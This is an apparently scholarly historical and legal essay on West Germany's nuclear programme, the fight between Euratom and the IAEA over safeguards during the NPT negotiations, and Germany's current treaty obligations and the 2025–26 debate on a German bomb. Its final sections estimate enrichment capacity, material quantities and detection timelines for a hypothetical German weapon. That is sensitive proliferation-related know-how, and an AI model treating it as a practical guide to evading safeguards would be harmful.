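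Kollert's other evidence is weaker than he suggests. The MZFR began as the "multi-purpose reactor", and the ministry added the word "research" when it could find no private operator. Krekeler, by then a Euratom commissioner, noted in February 1960 that the ministry had "camouflaged" a large reactor as an experimental one. Kollert quotes this, but Krekeler went on to explain in the same sentence that the disguise allowed the federal government to pay for a power station without departing from its free-market principles, so the government was hiding a subsidy.

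Krekeler's letter to Adenauer in September 1960, which survives as a corrected draft, is more revealing. Michel Debré, the French prime minister, had said that states without nuclear weapons were satellites. Krekeler called this foolish, because any country with a developed nuclear industry could make weapons without difficulty. He argued that it mattered whether a country gave them up freely or lacked the skill to make them. He therefore wanted West Germany to build a nuclear industry equal in quality to those of the other large industrial nations. Adenauer had already heard of these ideas and invited him to Bonn to explain them. Kollert takes the letter as the founding text of latent proliferation. It does show that a senior official, whose own institution was responsible for safeguards, valued civil technology for its military potential. But Krekeler was recommending that West Germany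 go without the weapons, and he ended by asking for larger subsidies, which this argument was a good way to justify to Adenauer.

Kollert thinks the programme followed a plan. The historian Joachim Radkau, whose 1983 history of the West German nuclear industry is the main rival account, thought it was confused because a weak ministry had failed to reconcile scientists, manufacturers and power companies who wanted different things. But Radkau accepted that Strauss had a special interest in the MZFR and that a wish to keep weapons possible had played some part at first, so the two accounts are closer on that reactor than on the programme as a whole.

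The power companies fit Radkau's account much better. They had little interest in nuclear power and even less in heavy water. The utility RWE did build a small light-water plant, and its director Heinrich Schöller explained in 1961 that if the state was going to do something stupid by building power stations too early, the company would rather do it itself and keep it under control. In February 1963 the ministry admitted to the utilities that it foresaw no acute energy shortage and promised them a free choice of reactor. The programme it adopted that May no longer listed plutonium and self-sufficiency among its main aims, and described light-water reactors as the best proven type. RWE and the Bavarian utility Bayernwerk were already building a light-water reactor at Gundremmingen under the joint programme with the United States, and the federal government had agreed to cover operating losses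 of up to 100 million marks.

This change is a problem for Kollert's theory. He argues that the early heavy-water reactors must have had a military purpose because they made no commercial sense. But when the government turned to reactors that made more commercial sense, he argues that it was building a broader base for the same weapons option. By that reasoning, almost any choice of reactor would support his theory. A government that mainly wanted good plutonium quickly would not have let the utilities choose freely, because light-water reactors relied on American fuel and operators had to shut them down to remove it.

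The Vereinigung Deutscher Wissenschaftler, an association of scientists concerned with the consequences of their work, published Kollert's study in July 2000. Kollert says it stopped distributing the study that autumn after members with links to the nuclear industry attacked its methods. Such critics had reputations to protect, but the study's lack of full references is a more important problem. Kollert planned to publish them in a book, which he abandoned when his funding ended. Some of his strongest claims, including the secret payment by the defence ministry, still need confirmation from the files.

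On the evidence he does print, people in the defence and atomic ministries probably wanted the MZFR partly for its military potential between about 1957 and 1961. It is much less likely that this motive governed the whole programme or lasted in this form after 1963.

Euratom's influence on these choices is hard to find. In September 1957 Walther Schnurr, a senior official of the atomic ministry, asked a committee whether West Germany should mine its own uranium to avoid the controls that came with imports. Maier-Leibnitz objected that nobody had an interest in refusing controls that merely verified peaceful use. The treaty took effect four months later and made the idea largely pointless, because Euratom's safeguards also covered uranium from German mines. The ministry still supported domestic mining, although the uranium cost at least four times as much as imports. West Germany also went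 on to build the reactors, even though inspection had removed the easiest way to hide plutonium.

In November 1965 the government and its advisers called for the Niederaichbach power station, the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant and a test reactor for the breeder project as a single "national emergency programme". According to Kollert, they were in a hurry because the United States and the Soviet Union were moving towards a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Bonn feared it might prohibit such plants in countries that did not yet have them.

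## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the fight over who inspects, 1967–1977

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) affirmed every member's right to civil nuclear energy and set no limit on reactors or reprocessing, so it did not prohibit the plants that West Germany was hurrying to build. But it closed most of the gaps that Adenauer had left in his 1954 promise, and it called for inspection by the IAEA, which Euratom had so far kept out of the country. The West German government disliked both changes, and its fight over who would inspect nearly stopped the treaty.

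### From a limited promise to a general one

Under the NPT, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them. Every other member had to promise not to make or otherwise acquire such weapons, or accept control over them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on these terms in late 1966, after Washington dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with West German participation, which Moscow opposed.

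| | Promise of 1954 | NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Making nuclear weapons at home | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Making them abroad, alone or with a partner | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Buying them, or receiving them from an ally | Allowed | Forbidden |
| To whom West Germany owed the promise | Its WEU partners | Every member, including the Soviet Union |
| Who was to inspect | The WEU, which had no nuclear experts | The IAEA |

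West Germany could therefore no longer plan to build a bomb with French partners on French soil. Opponents of the treaty objected just as much to taking on an obligation to Moscow. According to Küntzel, the Christian Democrat Alois Mertes told the Bundestag in 1974 that the allies might one day release West Germany from its 1954 promise or offer it access to nuclear weapons. The NPT would block both.

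In public, the West German government played down how much the treaty added to its existing commitments. On 1 July 1968, when the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 53 other states signed it, the government's spokesman said that West Germany had renounced making and acquiring atomic weapons in 1954. In fact, Adenauer had renounced only making them.

Bonn also wanted to preserve what its politicians called the European option, the possibility that a united Western Europe might own nuclear weapons. Washington read the treaty as allowing this only once a European federal state existed, but West German politicians wanted it allowed at an earlier stage of integration. In March 1967, Walter Hallstein, the German president of the Common Market's Commission, called the threat to this option the main question in the dispute.

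### Washington's first draft and Moscow's objection

On 31 January 1967 the Americans sent Bonn a draft of Article III, the inspection clause. It would have put all civil nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons under the IAEA. During a transitional period in the Euratom countries, the IAEA would check whether Euratom's system was adequate or carry out its own inspections.

The Soviet Union preferred having no inspection clause to one that recognised Euratom, whose members all belonged to NATO. The argument was that if some Arab states founded an "Arab-atom" to inspect themselves, nobody would trust it. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, said that he believed in Euratom's safeguards but had the problem of convincing 120 other nations.

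The charge of self-inspection was only partly fair. The Commission employed inspectors from several countries, and France had good reason to want them to watch German plutonium. Charles van Doren, an American official who worked on the treaty, told Küntzel that the United States had counted on the rivalry between France and Germany when it gave up its own inspections in 1958. But the Soviet government could not check the results of Euratom's inspections, and even the Americans could not judge them.

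Küntzel identifies a deeper weakness in Euratom's case. Its members said they were inspecting one another, but also that they were growing into one political community. The more they united, the closer they would come to inspecting themselves. If France and West Germany had revived their weapons talks of 1957–58, Euratom's inspectors, unlike the IAEA's, would have had no grounds to object to a declared military purpose.

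### What Euratom's defenders feared

The Euratom Commission rejected the American draft within days, and Bonn backed the Commission. *Crafting the Nuclear World Order (1950-1975)* (Mallard, 2010) reports that Adenauer, who died that April, called the proposed Article III a "Morgenthau plan squared", after the American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

German firms said that IAEA inspectors might steal their secrets, and worried especially about inspectors from the Soviet bloc. They did have secrets to protect, such as their work on centrifuges. But governments could refuse individual inspectors, and later gained the right to refuse citizens of any country that did not accept inspection itself, including the Soviet Union. The *Economist* suspected in March 1967 that espionage was mainly the industrialists' worry. It reported that some European officials and politicians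 were far more concerned that unequal inspection would prevent a political Europe with its own nuclear force.

The complaint about France was more substantial. Because France had nuclear weapons, it would face no IAEA inspection, whereas Euratom inspected civil plants in all six countries. The Commission feared that nuclear firms and laboratories would move to France to avoid a second set of inspectors. Monnet warned the US State Department that IAEA inspection would create an administrative border within the nuclear common market. But the equality he was defending was already incomplete, since France did not let Euratom inspect its military production.

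Bonn responded by demanding that the nuclear powers open their own civil plants to IAEA inspectors. This did nothing to stop proliferation, because a country that already has bombs does not need to divert fuel from a power station. But West German officials reasoned that if American firms had to accept inspectors too, Washington would have its own reasons to keep inspection light. President Johnson made the offer on 2 December 1967, and Britain followed two days later. The concession was small, as in 1985 the IAEA was inspecting only four of about 250 civil nuclear plants in the United States.

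Bonn and the Commission also had institutional reasons to prefer Euratom. West Germany paid more than a third of Euratom's costs, but its citizens held only three of about 150 senior posts at the IAEA in 1967. The Commission was defending one of the few powers it had left. "We defended it like lions," a participant in the later negotiations told Küntzel.

France's position is less clear. Mallard writes that France rejected the American draft and threatened to block inspection of any kind if Euratom's methods came to resemble the IAEA's. Küntzel, who interviewed a French participant, writes that France had no objection to the IAEA as long as it was exempt itself, and that it very much wanted West Germany to join the NPT. In his account, France therefore refused to support Euratom, because doing so would have given West Germany an excuse for staying out of the treaty. France may have done both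 at different times, but Küntzel's version fits better with West Germany's isolation, since its only reliable partners for most of 1967 were Italy and the Commission.

### A year of drafts

The negotiators went through five main versions of Article III, which Küntzel reconstructs from West German documents and interviews.

| Draft | Who would inspect in the Euratom countries | Response |
|---|---|---|
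| American, 31 January 1967 | The IAEA, after a transition | The Commission and Bonn rejected it |
| American, 3 April | Euratom, with the IAEA verifying its work. If they had no agreement after three years, the IAEA alone | Euratom's ministers rejected the deadline |
| American, 25 April, after talks with Bonn | As before, without the deadline | The Soviet Union rejected it |
| Joint American and Soviet, 1 September | Left to an agreement with the IAEA, which states could negotiate as a group within two years | The Benelux countries accepted it. Bonn, Rome and the Commission objected |
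| American, 2 November | Left to an agreement with the IAEA, with inspectors following materials rather than inspecting whole plants | The Soviet Union accepted it on 18 January 1968 |

William Foster and Alexei Roshchin, the American and Soviet negotiators, worked out the September draft in secret. Rusk had promised Brandt, the West German foreign minister, not to change the American text without consulting him, so each negotiator falsely presented the draft in his own capital as the other side's proposal.

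Bonn pressed for further concessions. In October Brandt complained to Rusk that the Americans had abandoned the April text, and asked for an initial treaty term of no more than five years. The *New York Times* reported that disarmament experts suspected West Germany and Italy of trying to kill the treaty by delaying it.

The Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, broke the deadlock by announcing on 24 October that the Netherlands would sign alone if its partners did not agree soon. Within days the five Euratom members without nuclear weapons settled on common principles. They would accept the IAEA on their territory, provided that it verified Euratom's inspections under a negotiated agreement, tracked materials rather than plants, and imposed no deadline after which it would take over. The arrangement also could not interfere with deliveries of nuclear material to the Community.

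By November, Washington and Moscow disagreed over half a sentence. The Americans wanted members to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" with the IAEA, while the Soviet text referred directly to the IAEA's existing system. Küntzel finds it hard to see what practical difference this made, but the American wording left more to later negotiation, and West Germany made good use of that. Moscow accepted the American wording in January as part of a larger bargain. The treaty would run for 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it, and no member would have to accept an amendment it had not ratified. In return, the Americans put on record that all parties must be able to trust the safeguards, and dropped a right to leave after 25 years.

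### Signature on conditions

West Germany still did not sign. In March 1968 it sent the disarmament conference in Geneva a memorandum with six further requests, which the Americans and British declined even to submit. The government agreed to join only after Brandt became chancellor in October 1969, and it signed on 28 November.

The West German government said the same day that it would not ask parliament to ratify the treaty until Euratom and the IAEA had reached an agreement that was based on verification and left Euratom's rights and duties intact. Inspections would have to track the flow of nuclear material at certain "strategic points", a phrase coined by the Karlsruhe physicist Wolf Häfele. Officials in Bonn imagined the ideal inspector as a gasman who could read the meter without entering the flat. According to Küntzel, researchers at Karlsruhe never managed to build instruments that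 made this possible, so the IAEA still needed human inspectors.

From June 1970 an IAEA committee drew up a model agreement for all NPT members. Werner Ungerer, the chief West German delegate, worked out many of its terms in private with his American counterpart, Myron Kratzer. The IAEA's statute gave inspectors access at all times to all places and data, but the model agreement capped the number of routine inspections and normally limited them to "strategic points". The delegates in effect defined a strategic point as any place that inspectors needed to see to do their work, which left room for later argument.

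This made inspection cheaper for operators and probably weaker. In 1970 the IAEA estimated that making a bomb from the plutonium in a reprocessing plant would take about ten days. To detect a theft in time, inspectors would have needed to take a full inventory every ten days, which would have made the plant very difficult to run. The committee gave up on tying inspections to that interval. Küntzel calls it a paradox that West Germany used its plans for fast breeders, which would bring tonnes of plutonium into civil use, to argue for less intrusive inspection.

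Japan insisted on the same treatment as Euratom. As a result, the model agreement gives every country a weaker form of the privilege that Euratom had claimed. Each country must have its own system of nuclear accounting, whose findings the IAEA then verifies.

### The agreement of 1973

Euratom and the IAEA began negotiating in Brussels on 9 November 1971. The Commission's delegate, Helmut Sigrist, said that Euratom would do the inspecting, while the IAEA would examine its methods and books and occasionally join inspections. David Fischer of the IAEA replied that the NPT had given the job to his agency, which was willing to cooperate with Euratom. The talks took seven rounds, according to the IAEA, and at the end the two sides were still arguing about the title. Fischer wanted to call the text a safeguards agreement and Sigrist a verification agreement. They chose a neutral title, but the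 West German government kept calling the agreement the *Verifikationsabkommen*.

Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the safeguards agreement with Euratom and the IAEA on 5 April 1973. France and Britain, which had nuclear weapons, did not take part. Specialists call the agreement INFCIRC/193, after its IAEA document number.

The *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (Centre for International Law, 1973) gives each side part of what it wanted. The IAEA applies its own safeguards, but does so to verify "findings of the Community's system". It must make full use of Euratom's work and also take independent measurements.

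A protocol divides the work between Euratom and the IAEA. Plant operators report to Euratom, which keeps the central accounts and sends the IAEA a monthly list of changes. The two bodies examine plant designs together, and Euratom can keep especially sensitive drawings on its own premises, where the IAEA can consult them. Before an inspection, Euratom tells the IAEA what it will check, so the IAEA can decide whether to attend. If IAEA inspectors attend, they normally observe the Euratom inspectors. They do their own checks if the two bodies have agreed on these in advance, or if an unforeseen need is "essential and urgent". Both bodies take their samples from the same randomly chosen batches.

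The amount of inspection also fell. By Küntzel's figures, for every 100 inspections the model agreement would have allowed at a plant, Euratom would make between 20 and 50, depending on the type of plant, and the IAEA between 6 and 15. IAEA staff would accompany about a fifth to a third of Euratom's visits.

Yet under the agreement, openly withdrawing material from inspection to make a bomb was a breach in itself, although the Euratom treaty's defence exemption permitted it. Article 14 still let a state withdraw material for a military purpose such as a submarine reactor, but the state had to inform the IAEA and make clear that the material would not go into a nuclear weapon. If the IAEA could not verify that nobody had diverted material to weapons, its board could report this to the United Nations Security Council.

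### Ratification

The Bundestag voted on the NPT on 20 February 1974. Brandt's coalition had a comfortable majority, but 90 of the 201 eligible voters among the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies opposed the treaty. Some objected to its basic purpose. Alfred Seidl, a leading Bavarian politician, had written in August 1973 that if Western Europe did not create a joint nuclear force within a reasonable time, any West German government would have to consider nuclear weapons for its own army.

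Karl Carstens, who led the Christian Democrats in parliament, called the NPT the classic example of an unequal treaty but voted for it anyway. His party had practical reasons to support it. Without the agreement with the IAEA, the United States would have had to stop supplying nuclear fuel. The government had also promised to declare that nothing in the treaty could hinder the development of a European Union with the appropriate powers, which was meant to protect the European option.

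West Germany deposited its ratification of the treaty on 2 May 1975, together with the other Euratom members without nuclear weapons. Euratom then had to rewrite its own regulations to fit the agreement with the IAEA, and the agreement did not take effect until 21 February 1977. The first IAEA inspectors arrived in West Germany the following month.

### Why Euratom's inspectors survived

Both superpowers had wanted the IAEA in charge of inspections, and Euratom was weak. Mallard, a sociologist, attributes Euratom's survival to how diplomats had written and understood the earlier treaties. He distinguishes three kinds of treaty rules. Everyone reads a clear rule the same way, an ambiguous rule leaves a question for later, and an opaque rule has a meaning that its drafters share but hide from outsiders. Mallard predicts that clear rules will survive a conflict with a later treaty, even after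 governments change, but that opaque rules will disappear because new officials can apply the public meaning.

Mallard tests his argument on the 1958 agreement between Euratom and the United States. Its sponsors spoke publicly of power reactors but privately expected it to lead to joint work on enrichment. Kennedy's officials kept to the public version, and the joint work never happened. But both sides had openly accepted that Euratom would inspect its own members, and a letter of July 1958 recorded that they would consult each other if the IAEA were to take over inspections. Monnet could therefore tell Washington in 1967 that it had no right to make the change alone. In Mallard's view, this clear rule prevailed over the NPT's vague Article III.

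Foster drew on the old texts to warn the Soviet side that the NPT would bind states, while Euratom, a separate legal person, owned the special fissile materials in civil use. Under the Soviet draft, he said, all of this material might escape inspection. Community ownership had made little difference to German firms, but it gave the Americans a reason to deal with Euratom as a party in its own right.

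But Mallard overstates how much of the old system survived. He writes that IAEA inspectors could visit plants if Euratom invited them, and that American material stayed outside IAEA safeguards. The text of the agreement reproduced by the Centre for International Law gives the inspectors a right to attend and covers all civil material "irrespective of its origin". Euratom had lost its monopoly on inspection, and its own inspectors lost access to some parts of plants when they went in with the IAEA, although the 1957 treaty had clearly promised them access "at all times". Clear wording had not helped the Commission when France shut its inspectors out of Marcoule, either.

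West German bargaining power explains more. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would have been worth little to Moscow without West Germany, and the British foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, said in 1969 that the treaty's whole future had depended on Bonn's attitude. Ungerer could negotiate in Vienna with the unspoken threat that West Germany would not ratify. Küntzel reports that the Soviet delegation gave way on strategic points partly for this reason and partly to reward Brandt's policy of reconciliation with the East. Mallard himself quotes Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who thought that delaying ratification had strengthened Euratom's hand. Japan, which had no Euratom treaty to invoke, also delayed ratification and won many of the same concessions.

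But Japan got lighter inspection of a national system, while West Germany got a multinational inspectorate that the IAEA had to treat as a partner. Bargaining power alone does not explain this difference. The Dutch and Belgians had little patience with Bonn's objections to the NPT, yet they too wanted a settlement compatible with the Euratom treaty. Most likely, the superpowers made concessions because they needed West Germany, and those concessions gave Euratom a role because it already existed.

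### A shield for German industry

Euratom had been protecting West Germany from other inspectors since 1958. In September 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to open their nuclear plants to the IAEA if West Germany did the same. West Germany did not take up the offer. Because Euratom was already inspecting its plants, it could refuse without appearing to reject inspection altogether.

The protection continued after IAEA inspections began. Inspectors came less often than the model agreement allowed, and a 1980 West German law let operators refuse checks that would expose confidential information. Fischer complained in 1985 that Euratom had put much of its effort into minimizing the IAEA's role.

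This arrangement left German firms dealing with two inspectorates. In December 1978 a private meeting of nuclear executives, politicians and specialists discussed whether Euratom was still worth the trouble. According to minutes quoted by Küntzel, some called its inspections "burdensome, expensive and superfluous". The chairman, the political scientist Karl Kaiser, replied that West Germany could not risk letting Euratom collapse, because it needed a *Schutzschild* (protective shield) for its interests abroad and must never stand alone in the international nuclear debate. Adenauer had made much the same argument in his directive of January 1956.

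Such a shield could work only as long as other governments believed in the inspections. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, confidence fell in the light inspections agreed in Brussels, especially for plants that separated plutonium or enriched uranium. The Soviet Union and the United States pressed the IAEA to reopen the terms. After several months of talks, Euratom accepted joint inspection teams at these plants. IAEA inspectors had equal rights on the teams instead of merely observing, and each body could evaluate the samples and data itself.

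## German nuclear status since 1975

The NPT bound West Germany from 1975, but the question of a German bomb came up again when Germany reunified in 1990. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had kept a say over the terms of reunification, and all four wanted Germany to renounce nuclear weapons again.

### The promise of 1990

The two German states and the four powers signed the Treaty on the Final Settlement with Respect to Germany, usually called the Two Plus Four Treaty, on 12 September 1990. In Article 3, both German governments confirm that they have renounced making, possessing or controlling nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They add that a united Germany will keep this promise and will have the same rights and obligations under the NPT as before.

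According to Riecke's 1990s study *Die Bundesrepublik Deutschland als Nichtkernwaffenstaat*, France cared most about this article. In December 1989 President François Mitterrand called the renunciation a condition of French acceptance of German unity. Two months later he asked Chancellor Helmut Kohl whether West Germany stood by it, and Kohl said yes. The French government also wanted a legally binding text, though lawyers considered one unnecessary because East Germany was joining the existing Federal Republic, whose treaty obligations continued.

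Until May 1990 the Western governments had spoken only of Germany giving up the manufacture and possession of nuclear weapons. The French foreign minister, Roland Dumas, then asked that it give up control of them as well. West Germany had never before given up control without qualification, but its negotiators took the word from the NPT and meant only to repeat what they had already promised. Robert Zoellick, who led the American delegation of officials, told the US Senate that "control" meant national control. NATO could therefore keep its arrangement for German aircraft to deliver American bombs in a war.

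In June the Soviet delegate, Alexander Bondarenko, proposed rules for verifying the renunciation. Nobody supported it, so the treaty created no inspectors of its own and left verification to Euratom and the IAEA.

### A new ban or an old one?

Whether Article 3 of the Two Plus Four Treaty is a separate ban on nuclear weapons would matter mainly if Germany left the NPT. A party can withdraw from the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but the Two Plus Four Treaty has no exit clause. If Article 3 binds Germany independently, Germany would still violate that treaty by building a bomb after leaving the NPT.

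The German parliament's research service has changed its emphasis on this point. In January 2020 it listed both treaties as obstacles to a German bomb (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages 2020). The service's *Rechtliche Grenzen einer etwaigen atomaren Bewaffnung Deutschlands* (2022) called the 1990 renunciation binding in international law. But *Atomare Bewaffnung Deutschlands und Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrag* (2024) described the NPT as the decisive instrument and the 1990 clause on the NPT as purely declaratory. The service reasoned that a treaty normally binds a state throughout its territory, even when that territory grows, so the NPT would have covered the former East Germany anyway. Five days later, *Völkerrechtliche Verpflichtungen aus dem Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrag* (2024) listed the renunciation among Germany's continuing obligations while repeating that it had created no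 new ones.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. The service has a good argument that Article 3 prohibited nothing new in 1990, but this leaves open whether Article 3 would still bind Germany if the NPT ceased to apply. A state can make the same commitment in two treaties, and the second can remain binding after the first ends.

In *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* on Völkerrechtsblog, Heyl (2026) thinks Germany might then be free. He points out that Article 3 preserves not only Germany's obligations under the NPT but also its rights, including the right to withdraw. He accepts that one could also read the article's second sentence, on the united Germany, as a new and permanent obligation. The negotiating history partly supports both readings. The German drafters wanted to add nothing, but France would have gained little by insisting on a binding text that Germany could cancel at three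 months' notice. The more likely reading is that the 1990 promise has the same content as the NPT but binds Germany separately.

Heyl also invokes the rule Adenauer had relied on, that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. The research service rejected this argument in February 2024 and again in Deutscher Bundestag's *Loslösung vom Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrag* (2026). It saw no objective change in external circumstances, and noted that a state cannot use the rule against a treaty that fixes a border, as this one does. Heyl replies that the United States has since begun to act differently, for example by announcing on 1 May 2026 that it would withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany. He thinks Germany could drop Article 3 and keep the border clauses.

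A reader's comment under the article alludes to a difficulty with this. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can drop a single clause only if that clause was not an essential basis of the other parties' consent to the whole treaty. On Riecke's account, the Western allies would not have agreed to unification without the renunciation, so it seems to be one of the hardest clauses in the treaty to drop on its own.

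### What is left of the 1954 promise

Riecke still counted Adenauer's promise as valid in the 1990s because it was tied to membership of the Western European Union (WEU), which still existed then. The *Statement of the Presidency of the Permanent Council of the WEU* (2010) announced that the ten members would end the WEU's founding treaty because the European Union had acquired its own mutual defence clause. It did not mention the German renunciation. The Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank, records in its entry *Protocol No. II on Forces of Western European Union* that this protocol ended for Germany on 30 June 2011. Protocol III, which recorded the renunciation, belonged to the same treaty and almost certainly ended with it.

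One could still argue that Adenauer's declaration binds Germany as a unilateral undertaking, and Heyl leaves this question open. Even if binding, the declaration would add little, because it covers only manufacture on German territory.

The promise has survived more clearly in German law. The War Weapons Control Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Gesetz über die Kontrolle von Kriegswaffen*, 1961) now has a section banning nuclear weapons, another setting criminal penalties and a third on nuclear tasks within NATO. As amended in February 2025, the act (*Kriegswaffenkontrollgesetz*, 1961) still begins its list of weapons with those Germany "has renounced" making, and it exempts equipment and substances for civilian purposes much as the 1954 annex did. The ban applies to the people who would work on the weapons, but parliament could repeal it.

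| Instrument | What it forbids Germany | Who checks | How Germany could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Making, acquiring or controlling nuclear weapons | The IAEA, with Euratom | Three months' notice |
| Two Plus Four Treaty | Making, possessing or controlling them | No body of its own | Consent of all parties, or a disputed claim of changed circumstances |
| 1954 promise | Making them on German territory | Nobody since the WEU closed | Its treaty basis probably ended in 2011 |
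| Euratom treaty | Using nuclear material other than as declared, or against a supplier's conditions | Euratom | The EU's withdrawal procedure, which Britain used to leave in 2020 |
| War Weapons Control Act | Nuclear weapons, apart from NATO tasks | German authorities and courts | A vote in parliament |

The NPT has the most practical force because it is the only one of these international bans with inspectors. The Two Plus Four Treaty would be harder to leave, but the other parties would have to detect and respond to any German violation themselves. Leaving the NPT would also end Germany's part in the IAEA's safeguards agreement with Euratom, which lasts only while its members belong to the NPT. Euratom's own inspections would continue.

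### Plants and materials

Germany shut down its last three power reactors on 15 April 2023. It also has no way to separate plutonium on an industrial scale, since the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant closed in 1990 and the industry had abandoned a larger one at Wackersdorf the year before. Roughly 10,000 tonnes of used fuel remain in storage. About 1 per cent of that is plutonium, which comes to some 100 tonnes, or more than 12,000 of the IAEA's "significant quantities" of 8 kg each. But the plutonium is still mixed into intensely radioactive fuel, and long use in power reactors has made it less suitable for bombs.

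Enrichment is the more important capability. The plant at Gronau, near the Dutch border, belongs to Urenco, which grew out of the 1970 agreement with Britain and the Netherlands. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE share the rest. In the 1970 agreement, the three states also committed not to let their joint technology help any state without nuclear weapons acquire them. Western Europe thus pooled enrichment, as France had wanted in 1956, but with different partners and outside Euratom.

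The Gronau enrichment plant can perform about 3.6 million separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort, a year. Turning natural uranium into one significant quantity of 90 per cent material takes about 5,400 units. That is half a day of the plant's capacity, or less if it starts with uranium already enriched for reactors. Production would take much longer in practice because the centrifuges are connected to make reactor fuel, so engineers would have to reconnect some of them or pass the material through repeatedly. Even so, Germany has a far stronger nuclear weapons option than the closure of its power stations suggests.

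The largest research reactor, at Garching near Munich, was designed for fuel enriched to about 93 per cent. Each fuel element contains about 7.5 kilograms of uranium-235, so a significant quantity would require more than three fresh elements. Mainz has a much smaller reactor, and several universities have very low-power training reactors. At Lingen, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, the company that the Commission placed under administration in 1990, makes fuel for power stations abroad.

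Euratom and the IAEA both inspect all these sites. Since 2004 the IAEA has also had wider rights under an additional protocol, a type of agreement it developed after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991. IAEA inspectors can visit places not declared as holding nuclear material and swab surfaces for particles that may reveal past enrichment.

Euratom's rules have changed recently. A 2022 evaluation, which the European Commission cited in its proposal for reform, found that the 2005 regulation had gradually become less effective as technology and the industry changed. The European Commission (2025) announced that the new regulation, 2025/974, would enter into force on 6 July 2025. Officials describe its approach as more graded. According to *Accession to the European Union treaty*, a list of rules kept by the Lithuanian nuclear regulator, VATESI, four of the new annexes have applied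 since 16 December 2025, but most of the old ones remain in use until 16 October 2028.

Mildenstein's figures for unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 2021 cover the whole Community, so they do not show how many of these inspections took place in Germany. Because of the closures, inspectors in Germany now deal with more sealed casks and fewer operating reactors.

### The debate of 2025 and 2026

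In May 2025 the German government was still defending the NPT without reservation. *German statement during the 3rd Preparatory Committee* (Permanent Mission of Germany to the UN, 2025) credits the treaty with preventing the dozens of nuclear powers that some had predicted in the 1960s. That summer Jens Spahn, who led the Christian Democrats in parliament, called for a European deterrent under German leadership (Jaeckel, *Deutschlands Griff nach der Atombombe*, 2025). He was responding to doubts about whether the United States would still defend Europe.

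Chancellor Friedrich Merz has rejected a German bomb but not French help. In January 2026 he said that the Two Plus Four Treaty and the NPT meant Germany was not free to decide whether to have nuclear weapons. In February he added that he did not want Germany to consider developing its own, though he thought it should examine France's standing offer of talks. He also asked whether France and Britain could match American protection. On 2 March the French and German governments announced a high-level nuclear steering group, and Germany promised to keep to the NPT. The same day President Emmanuel Macron ruled out joint planning, joint execution or any shared decision on use. Germany would therefore have a smaller role than it has in NATO, where its own aircraft would carry American bombs.

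Some German specialists doubt that French weapons would be enough. *The road to the bomb*, published by a news site critical of German foreign policy, summarises an analysis in the journal *Internationale Politik*, according to which France aims to deter Russia by threatening to destroy its decision-making centres but has no tactical weapons to answer a limited nuclear attack in Eastern Europe. The same specialists advise caution about a German bomb. Heyl adds that France will elect a president by April 2027 and that the winner could cancel any arrangement. He also reports that the European Nuclear Study Group found only "less bad" options when it compared American protection, French and British protection, a joint European force, new national arsenals and no deterrent at all.

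Heyl wants Germany to look for a legal way out of Article 3 while offering to renegotiate the nuclear order, to give the nuclear powers a reason to provide better guarantees. He does not argue that Germany needs a bomb. *Unfastening old shackles*, on the same critical site, reports that Ernst-Jörg von Studnitz, a former ambassador to Russia, also believes changed circumstances could release Germany from the Two Plus Four Treaty.

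Threatening to leave the NPT has a weakness as a bargaining tactic. West Germany won concessions in 1968 and 1969 by delaying its entry into the treaty, which Moscow badly wanted it to join. A threat to leave would alarm the neighbours whose trust Germany relies on, and Poland has already said it would not rule out nuclear weapons of its own.

Opponents object to other nuclear weapons as well as a national bomb. Sauter (2024), in *European Nuclear Weapons*, argues that a European arsenal would also violate international law. Jaeckel, writing for an association of lawyers against nuclear arms, blames the danger of proliferation on the nuclear powers' failure to disarm as the NPT requires. He puts the world total at 12,241 nuclear weapons, 2,100 of them on high alert. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor calls for Germany to return the American bombs and join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.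 The German government has refused, arguing that the treaty conflicts with its NATO membership.

Euratom is rarely mentioned in the legal argument. Neither Heyl nor any of the five Bundestag research papers discusses it, because their subject is legal prohibitions and the Euratom treaty does not prohibit nuclear weapons. Their account of what would follow an exit from the NPT therefore omits that Euratom's inspectors would still be at Gronau and that Germany would still need the Commission's consent for new uranium agreements.

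### If Germany decided to build

A German government that wanted a bomb would probably choose enriched uranium, since Germany has an enrichment plant, at Gronau, but no reprocessing plant. One significant quantity would require about six tonnes of natural uranium, which would fit in one of the large steel cylinders in which Gronau receives its uranium.

If the government first tried to do this secretly at Gronau, inspectors would very probably notice a missing cylinder or uranium enriched well above the declared level, though perhaps not within the 7 to 10 days the IAEA estimates it takes to turn highly enriched metal into bomb parts. Inspectors weigh cylinders, compare them with the records and test the uranium's enrichment. Operators must also declare changes to a plant's technical characteristics and provide a programme of activities, as the headings of the European Commission's new regulation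 indicate. Urenco's British and Dutch owners might notice sooner than the inspectors.

The Commission could then demand the material back, put the company under outside administration and take Germany to the Court of Justice. The IAEA, whose inspectors also visit the plant, could report the case to the UN Security Council. None of these bodies could physically take the uranium from a government determined to keep it.

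Euratom would have more trouble finding a hidden plant elsewhere, because it does not routinely search for undeclared work. The IAEA would have a better chance under its additional protocol. Neither could count on finding a small team designing a bomb without nuclear material. At that stage, the main restraint would be the War Weapons Control Act, under which the government would be asking its engineers to commit a crime.

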